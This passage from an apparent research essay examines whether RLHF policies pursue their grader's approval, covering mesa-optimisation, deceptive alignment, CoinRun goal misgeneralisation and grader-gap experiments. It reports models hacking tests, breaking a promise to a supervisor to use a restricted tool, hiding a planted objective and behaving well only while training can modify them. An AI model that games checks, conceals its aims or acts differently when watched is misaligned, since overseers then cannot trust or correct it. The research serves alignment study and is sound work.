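Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the policy is close to optimal for some reward. Critics can object that a poorly optimised policy has no well-defined reward to recover. The objection is relevant here because the comparison with the reward model is meant to detect incomplete optimisation.

Taken literally, the objection fails for the implicit reward. By construction, any policy that gives some probability to every answer the reference model can write is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, given the same reference model and $\beta$. But adding random noise to a model's parameters would also produce an implicit reward, and nobody would say the noisy model preferred the answers that happened to become more likely.

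The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. If developers fine-tuned a model on new documents before RL, comparing the final policy with the model from before fine-tuning would count the documents' effects as reward. Gao and colleagues observed that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and the formula can't separate those changes from the ones the reward caused.

Poor optimisation also takes different forms, as the three-answer table shows. The evenly undertrained policy is far from optimal for the original reward, but its recovered reward still ranks all the answers correctly. For the policy that missed the best answer, the recovered reward ranks the middle answer first. This reward is well defined and accurately reflects the policy's failure.

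The experiments give the objection more support. When Joselowitz and colleagues applied their method to a poorly trained 70-million-parameter policy, the recovered reward classified toxic text with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. It gave toxic and non-toxic sentences almost identical average scores, about 406 and 407. The researchers treat such a failure as a sign of bad RLHF. But the failure could also come from the recovery method, which had to learn from outputs that mixed toxic and harmless text.

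A recovered reward is useful if it predicts something beyond the data used to calculate it. One check is to fit a simple reward function to the log-ratios on some prompts, then test whether it predicts which answers became more likely on other prompts. If a function fitted to cookery questions works on new cookery questions but not on questions about contracts, the policy's behaviour on contracts doesn't follow the preferences it learned for cookery.

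A researcher could also test the objection with paraphrases, by writing each of several contract clauses in ten ways and calculating the implicit reward of every version. If the scores vary more between wordings of one clause than between different clauses, the implicit reward mostly reflects phrasing, and the objection holds for those prompts. The researcher should run the same test on the reward model, since Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models trained on chat also became less accurate when answers were reworded.

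## Arguments over what a trained policy does without its reward model

A reward recovered from a policy's probabilities describes how the policy behaves, but not the computation that produces the behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap's behaviour fits the objective of keeping water in the bottle, but the only optimiser involved was the person who designed the cap.

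An RLHF policy could do no optimising of its own, if all the optimising happened during training. It could also run its own search, or work out what its grader approves of and aim for that. These possibilities lead to different predictions about how the policy will behave on prompts unlike those in training.

### Reinforced habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce policies that aim at reward. The argument has three premises:

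1. Reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy. It isn't a goal that the algorithm hands to the policy.
2. The adjustments strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action.
3. Those computations mostly concern the task, because the policy was dealing with the task when it earned the reward.

If these hold, training builds habits and aims related to the task. In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. The AI might later learn what the button does, but pressing it would only make the AI more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

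Turner argues that training selects equally strongly for anything that goes along with a high score, in reply to the objection that selecting policies that score well should favour those that aim at the score. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as much for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. These examples show that selection doesn't guarantee reward-seeking, but they don't show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

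For an RLHF policy, the third premise is the weakest. Turner's argument covers policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, but he hadn't analysed what changes when training starts from a pre-trained language model. The pre-training text may have described graders and reward models, so RL could strengthen computations about graders from the start. Turner also concedes that training on a broad mix of tasks, as RLHF does, may favour thinking about reward, because this helps with every task while each task-specific habit helps with only one.

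Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the post, later clarified that reward-seeking is compatible with its main point. He considers some forms of it very likely, citing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hacked the tests meant to check its code. He is less sure how strategic such behaviour will become. The example doesn't settle the dispute, because a policy that doesn't seek reward could also tamper with tests if tampering had earned reward in training.

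Shard theory, which Turner helped develop, extends the idea of reinforced habits. It describes a trained agent as a set of learned motivations, or "shards", each of which influences decisions mainly in situations like those that strengthened it. An unfamiliar prompt may activate an unusual combination of shards. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that shard theory is essentially a description of amortised agents. Turner has since become less attached to predicting which shards will form, because he expects the most influential systems to be language models combined with tools and surrounding software, not networks with strong aims of their own.

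### Whether habits make a policy safer

The Conjecture post concludes that amortised agents are probably much safer overall than direct optimisers. It argues that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can find a plan that is nothing like its earlier behaviour, whereas an amortised agent should stay close to what it did before. If the training distribution gives little probability to dangerous behaviour, extra computation should make the amortised agent safer by helping it match that distribution more closely. The post also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortised agents.

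The post lists several exceptions. The network may misgeneralise and give dangerous behaviour more probability than it should. The training data may already contain dangerous behaviour, so developers have to design the data as carefully as the reward. Finally, training may produce a direct optimiser inside the network, in which case developers would overestimate the system's safety and underestimate how far its abilities generalise.

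Staying close to past behaviour is also safe only if that behaviour suits the new situation. A coding agent might learn in a disposable test environment to delete any folder that blocks its work. On a company's server, the same habit could destroy customer records, even though the agent would be doing nothing new. A reward model that detected the danger would give the deletion a very low score.

One commenter pointed out that nearly any system can be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't by itself make a system benign. Another doubted that developers can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from how performance improves with scale, because those trends come from familiar data and nobody can list all the unfamiliar inputs a system might meet.

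The conclusion is weaker still for systems that combine learned habits with search. In a comment on a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Beren wrote that he expects AI to develop in this direction and that most of the danger lies there. He gave AlphaGo as an example of such a system. Turner replied that he agreed with several of these points.

### A search with its own objective

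Hubinger and colleagues use the term *mesa-optimiser* for a learned model that internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Training evaluates only the outputs, so this internal objective may differ from the one the developers used.

They use a simple model to explain why training might produce such a search. Training has a total amount of optimisation $P$ to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. It can spend this directly on good behaviour for each of $N$ kinds of situation, or it can build a search that contributes $x$ bits in whichever situation arises. Building the search costs $f(x)$. The best choice is

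$$x^*=\underset{x}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best search contributes 5 bits out of a total of about 1,000, so nearly all the bits come from habit. With 100 kinds, it contributes 50 bits out of 125. With 200 or more, training should devote everything to the search.

In the model, every situation needs completely different behaviour. This exaggerates the advantage of search for RLHF, since answers to most prompts need the same grammar, facts and manners. Hubinger and colleagues also note that developers of many systems spend far more computation on training than on running them, which favours habits over search. Long or complicated tasks favour search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to encode than the route through one large maze.

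If a search does develop, the policy may be skilful in a new context but pursue the wrong objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, since both lead to the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate expertly to those objects instead of the doors. Similarly, an RLHF policy could write an answer that meets its learned objective very well but gets a low score from the reward model.

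The Conjecture post argues that current networks probably cannot contain a powerful search. A network runs through a fixed number of layers before producing each token and has no built-in way to repeat a step or explore branches. Commenters replied that nobody knows what architecture a search needs, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something similar is happening inside them. Another commenter objected that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour without search.

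### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess offers a way to test the argument about depth. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied its policy network alone, which has 15 layers and chooses a move in one pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

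The network represents each square of the board separately, so the researchers could replace its internal activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. They then measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the activity for the square where the player would land on the *next* turn had an effect equivalent to reducing the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The average effect was more than three times that of the most important unrelated square. A simple probe could also read that future move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

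Search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense requires comparing alternatives, so following one line of play doesn't qualify. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence of comparison in 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak.

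A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't rule out some planning, at least for a few moves on a small board. These experiments don't show that the network compares lines of play using an explicit objective, and chess has far fewer possible actions than open-ended writing.

A network can also find a good move internally and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it did in solved ones.

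The final layers tended to favour cautious play. Most of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles were forceful, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

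This case resembles the gap between a policy and its reward model because Leela's developers train the policy to match the results of tree search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, whose positions had probably never come up in training, and it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. The network's estimate of who would win also favoured the correct move over the move the policy chose in 97% of cases. The policy therefore departed from its training target on these positions even though the network had computed the right answer.

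The researchers picked these puzzles because the network failed them, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary play. But they show that the first two views can both be partly right about one network, because learned habits can override the results of look-ahead. A researcher who finds planning inside an RLHF policy would still have to check whether the planning determines its answers.

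### Aiming at the grader's approval

A policy could also use what it knows about its grader. The argument for this starts from Turner's concession about broad training. RLHF tasks vary, but a grader scores every answer, so predicting the grader's preferences helps on every prompt. When doing the task well and pleasing the grader lead to different answers in training, RL reinforces whatever pleased the grader. A capable language model can learn about graders from its pre-training text, its instructions or patterns in its tasks.

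Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the training objective can enter a policy. The policy can *internalise* it, so that its own objective comes to match, or *model* it as a fact about the world, as a student knows what an examiner likes. A policy that only models the objective might, for example, make the grader's approval its aim, or seek approval as a means to something else. They call the second case *deceptive alignment*.

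In the paper's toy example, an agent runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three.

Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Ordinary chat training does little to encourage such an objective, because each reply is scored separately. Hubinger and colleagues think training is most likely to encourage one where actions in one episode have lasting effects on later episodes. They presented deceptive alignment in 2019 as a possibility for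 future systems.

Even a policy that really aims at approval optimises its beliefs about the reward model's scores rather than the scores themselves, and those beliefs may be wrong in an unfamiliar context. They may also concern a different grader, such as the user or the company's staff. If the policy concludes that nobody will grade the answer, the view that it aims at approval doesn't by itself predict what it will do.

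### What each view predicts

The views give different predictions where the reward model and the policy's habits favour different answers. Suppose the human comparisons included contracts, but RL training covered only everyday chat, where friendly, reassuring answers earned the most reward. A user then asks for a rental agreement. Because the reward model learned from the comparisons, it gives its highest scores to precise clauses that state what happens if the tenant stops paying. In the table, a policy with an internal search is assumed to have learned to please the reader, since that matched the reward in chat.

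| View | Likely draft | If the policy learns that a strict lawyer will grade it | With more time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced habits | Friendly and vague about penalties | Little change, unless similar information affected answers in training | More detail in the same style |
| Internal search for ways to please the reader | Skilful and easy to like, with the unwelcome clauses missing | Little change if the user is still the reader | Better at pleasing the user, and perhaps further from the reward model's choice |
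| Aiming at the grader's approval | Precise, if the policy predicts the grader's taste correctly | Stricter clauses | Closer to what the policy expects the grader to approve |
| Approval as a means to another aim | Precise while the policy expects grading to affect its training | Stricter clauses, if the grade could lead to modification | Better at telling when a grade matters |

A wide reward gap wouldn't show whether a policy is acting from habit or searching for answers that meet the wrong objective, because its answers would score badly either way. The kind of failure is more informative. Habit should produce clumsy answers that resemble old ones, while a misdirected search should produce capable answers that consistently favour something other than the reward.

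Changing what the policy is told about the grader is a better test of approval-seeking, but it also has a confound. RLHF policies learn to follow instructions, and "a strict lawyer will grade this" sounds like an instruction to write strictly. The researcher would need to convey the grader's preferences without suggesting that the user shares them.

### Deliberation without the reward model

The contrast between a fast policy and a slow search is less clear when a model reasons step by step before answering. People also combine the two. According to the Conjecture post, they act mostly from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy to concentrate.

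Written reasoning gets around the limit on depth. If a network with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs all 60 layers for each token and can read the tokens it has already written. It can propose a plan, find a flaw and try another. The Conjecture post distinguishes an optimiser inside one pass through the network from one that forms across many passes and stores its intermediate results in the text. According to the post, the second type is difficult to form in ordinary text prediction, but scratchpads and external memory exist to pass information forward in this way. The post also warns that a model might hide information for later use in text that looks innocent.

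Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then makes the model more likely to produce chains like the ones that succeeded. Deliberation is partly a search and partly a learned habit, because training determines which ideas the model tries and when it stops.

Unlike best-of-n, a deployed reasoning model has to choose among its candidates by its own judgement. Suppose it thinks of $n$ drafts and gives each one an internal rating, and that these ratings and the reward model's scores both follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$. The reward model's average score for the chosen draft, measured in standard deviations above the average draft, is then

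$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n \text{ standard normal draws}]$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | 16 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same ranking as the reward model) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

If RL training made the correlation 0.8 on familiar prompts, thinking would achieve most of the gain available from best-of-n on those prompts. If the correlation fell to 0.1 on contracts, even 1,000 drafts would barely help. If it became negative, longer thinking would lower the answer's reward model score. Users could still get better answers if the reward model's scores for contracts were wrong.

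More time can also change which strategies a policy finds. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system with the wrong objective that behaves well only because it has found a simple, harmless way to pursue that objective. After running for longer, it finds a more complicated strategy that its developers wouldn't want. A test that allows only brief reasoning could miss the second strategy.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela chess program with different search budgets, it played the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles if given enough search. It needed more search because the final layers' bias towards cautious moves directed it to other moves first. The search could recover because checkmate is exact and Leela's own estimates of who would win usually favoured the right move. A language model has no such guarantee when it evaluates its own draft of a contract.

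Researchers could test whether deliberation brings a policy closer to its reward model by repeating the four-step comparison described earlier with several limits on reasoning length. They would score only the final answers and keep those to a similar length, because many reward models give higher scores to long ones. If scores rose with thinking time on familiar prompts but stayed flat on contracts, the policy's own judgement would probably have failed to transfer. If the scores fell while the judge's ratings rose, the policy would be correcting the reward model's mistakes. Researchers could also add an excellent draft to the policy's own and ask it to choose, which would show whether it had failed to generate a good answer or failed to recognise one.

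## Experiments on whether behaviour follows what the grader rewards

A policy that earns high reward in training may be acting from habit, pursuing a goal that happens to coincide with the reward, or aiming at the grader's approval. All three lead to the same answers in training, but researchers can tell them apart by changing something that stayed constant there. In an early experiment, researchers moved an object in a video game. In more recent ones, they change what a language model has learned about its grader.

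### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it using PPO. The agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

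For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, so the failure came entirely from what the policy had learned from it.

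Counting coins alone would have hidden much of this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, versus 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The original training levels varied widely in layout, but this didn't help because the coin was always in the same place. Developers therefore need to vary the feature that will later change, but they may not know which one that is.

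PPO's value model, or *critic*, estimates future reward and helps train the policy, but it doesn't choose the agent's moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. A policy that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there or turned back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

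The game rewarded the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. A search guided by the critic would have left the agent standing beside the wall. By the critic's estimates, the policy did worse than this search would have, but matching the search wouldn't have collected more coins. The parallel with RLHF is loose, because a critic predicts future reward whereas a reward model scores a finished answer. Still, the policy and the critic that helped train it clearly generalised differently from the same experience.

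A wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from a loss of skill. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely an agent's path was under a policy heading for some square with how likely it was under an arbitrary policy with no goal. When an agent went to the place where its goal used to be, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. When an agent got stuck because its starting point had moved, the probability was 7%.

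This calculation soon becomes impractical in larger settings and requires a list of possible goals. Researchers working with language models have instead tested one candidate goal, the grader's approval.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some internal notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. A "belief" is information that the model uses as if it were true.

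The simplest test is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a block of metadata showed that a grader would reward even ones. A late checkpoint of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, answered 4. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.)

However, capable models can recognise such tests. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. In another example, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. It was still seeking reward, but a simple count would have recorded it as following the user.

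Højmark and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning to change the models' beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers a certain coding style. In one video script, solutions that use list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, pass 96% of code-quality checks. The documents describe the grader's preferences but never show a model acting on them, because the fine-tuned model might copy that behaviour.

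Teaching the model one belief isn't enough to show that its behaviour follows what the grader rewards. If it starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them too, or the documents may just have made comprehensions more prominent.

In early trials on models trained to please a particular party, the test couldn't identify whom a model had learned to please, because behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions.

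The solution was to teach two opposing preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. An accompanying OpenAI post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the *grader gap* as

$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

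Here $G_f$ means the grader prefers feature $f$, $D_{\neg f}$ means the opposing party prefers the alternative, and $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is the share of answers with feature $f$. The hypothetical figures below show, in percentage points, how often a model writes comprehensions when the grader prefers them minus how often it does when the grader prefers loops.

| Model | Only the grader's preference taught | Grader and users given opposite preferences |
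|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | +80 | +80 |
| Follows users, and assumes they agree with the grader unless it learns otherwise | +70 | −80 |
| Follows neither | 0 | 0 |

With one belief, the models that follow the grader and the users look much alike. With opposing beliefs, their gaps have opposite signs.

The paper reports many of its results in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as a rise from 95% to 98%.

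### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. The documents set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation against one another in every possible pair. The three style choices were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting the program fail. Covering every combination took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

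Højmark and colleagues gave the copies 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these included a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only coding style counted towards the gap. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew against every opposing party between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that each grader gap grew.

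| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after making a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

The evidence was weakest for the agentic programming exercises, which are probably the closest to everyday coding work. The probabilities of 1.000 also overstate the certainty. They account for random variation in the models' answers, but the study used only one o3 training run and one fine-tuned copy per setting, and another run or copy might give a different result.

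Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including the possibility that later checkpoints recalled the documents better. On the ten added dilemma tasks, among answers with the longest reasoning, about 11% mentioned the taught preferences at the late checkpoint and 1% at the early one. An early checkpoint that rarely recalled the documents would show a small gap even if it was very sensitive to graders.

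To check this, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one preference and got none wrong. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each party. But on the ten dilemma tasks, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and none on several tasks, so the check depends on a few unusual answers. The rise also appeared in raw percentages, and longer reasoning didn't explain it.

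Alternatively, the later checkpoints may have become more sensitive to anything associated with good code. A code grader is more closely tied to programming than users, company leaders or European law are. Højmark and colleagues could test this explanation by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so. The rise on the dilemma tasks is some evidence against it, although those tasks also involved writing code.

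### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test honesty. They taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught others the reverse. They gave the models a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

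| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so the leadership's demand for honesty made little difference when the grader rewarded completion. When the grader rewarded honesty, the model mostly kept its promise, even though the leadership wanted the task done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

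A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. But the documents described situations similar to the one in the broken-promise test, where a rule obstructed a task. A model might not apply what it had learned in a less familiar situation. Højmark and colleagues found that models often recalled a taught belief when asked about it directly but failed to use it in a task.

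### Checking the measure on models with known aims

To check that the grader gap reflects what a model has learned to pursue, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it was trained to please. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points.

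The user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users on the other three evaluations. The researchers attribute this to the training, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version learned its new aim less thoroughly than the others. Training did move it towards users, but the test can evidently get the direction of a model's preference wrong when a new aim competes with an older tendency.

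They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with tests the models could cheat. Both learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the training had affected the gpt-oss model more strongly.

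These results are for comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, which suggests that reward-hacking training made the models more responsive to graders in general and didn't just teach them particular tricks.

The gpt-oss increase is too large to be chance variation between fine-tuning runs. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. The five runs shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. The Kimi gap against users alone rose from 0 to 7 points, much closer to what chance could produce.

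The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. Afterwards, the gpt-oss reward hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model. But it still cheated 39% of the time by writing a special case into its solution to make an impossible test pass, compared with 16% for the original model.

The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to unreleased or specially trained models. However, a single model might also favour the grader because the documents about graders were more believable than those about users. Comparisons between versions of one model are more reliable, because all the versions learned from the same documents.

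### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers used a similar technique to build a model with a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. The model exploited supposed flaws in RLHF reward models and concealed that it was doing so. The researchers did not release the model, but Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B and released their version (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

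Both models first learned from documents describing 52 fictional biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and mark down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Reward models also supposedly give extremely low scores to answers acknowledging that flaws in RLHF may have affected a model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then trained the original model to exploit the biases and hide its objective.

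Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO instead. They sampled several answers to each prompt, some with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. A language model then counted how many relevant biases each answer used. For training, they paired the two answers with the highest counts against the two with the lowest, so no real reward model scored the answers.

Both projects left five of the biases described in the documents out of this later training. If a model exploits these biases too, it has learned more than the specific behaviours that the training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite the original project as showing that models act on taught beliefs about reward models more generally.

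In the December 2025 replication, DPO also increased exploitation of both the trained and held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced it for the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant but unused. Supervised fine-tuning would then have taught the model to ignore those biases, while DPO learned from the contrast between answers that exploited many biases and those that exploited few.

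The exploitation training did not include the held-out biases, but the model had seen them in the documents, so it might have learned to act out anything in the documents rather than to please reward models. A further test used preferences that appeared in neither the documents nor the exploitation training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models liked a feature such as bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the model used that feature more than when the report attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician.

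That difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, but only slightly in the Llama model, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The open replication therefore confirms that a model can extend reward exploitation to other biases it already knows about, but gives little evidence that it will exploit new ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used DPO to teach the model to hide its objective. Before this step, the model often described the biases when questioned, but afterwards it almost never did. They then examined the network with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the original documents. In the unmodified Llama model, that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its meaning wasn't specific to reward models.

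*Diff Mining* (2026) recovered some of the taught biases by looking for tokens whose scores fine-tuning had changed. Words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" pointed to particular biases, while "AI" pointed to their shared theme. This method shows what a model has learned, but not whether that affects its behaviour.

### When beliefs about the grader are wrong

None of these tests measured whether a policy's actual reward model would score its answers highly. If a policy believes that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it may add chocolate to onion soup, and its actual reward model may give that recipe a low score.

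A simple calculation shows how reward-seeking and mistaken beliefs combine. Suppose a policy chooses between two styles, and in a share $g$ of answers it picks the one it believes the grader prefers. In the rest it picks at random. If its beliefs are right with probability $a$, its choices match the grader's real preference with probability

$$\tfrac12+g\left(a-\tfrac12\right)$$

In this simplified model, $g$ is the grader gap. The table uses the gpt-oss-120b gaps before and after reward-hacking training, with hypothetical values of $a$.

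| Grader gap | Beliefs right 95% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points | 65% | 53% | 43% |
| 86 points | 89% | 59% | 33% |

A more reward-seeking policy matches the grader more often as long as its beliefs about what the grader rewards are better than chance, but its agreement with the grader also falls more when those beliefs become unreliable. If the policy understands its reward model well on everyday chat but poorly on contracts, this alone could widen the reward gap on contracts. The grader gap doesn't measure the accuracy of the policy's beliefs, $a$, so it can't show whether this happens.

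Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that involved a model's actual training reward. Researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader during coding tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well. The changes mostly affected style and presentation, and the representation was less active in deployment than in training.

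These results also may not apply to RLHF. The documents in the o3 study describe an automated grader for programming tasks with checkable answers. These tasks often contain obvious clues about how the grader works, such as a file of unit tests, whereas a chat prompt rarely indicates which responses a human-preference reward model would score highly. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of rewards in conversation, but they tested only coding.

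OpenAI hasn't released the o3 checkpoints, so outside researchers can't repeat that part of the study. But Apollo Research has published the documents, which researchers could adapt for an open RLHF policy whose reward model is also available. They would first ask the policy which of two answers the reward model prefers, on familiar chat prompts and on contracts, and check its predictions against the real scores. They would then change its beliefs about the reward model and see whether its drafts changed to match. If its predictions were accurate for chat but poor for contracts, and its drafts followed them in both cases, mistaken beliefs would explain at least part of any extra reward gap on contracts.
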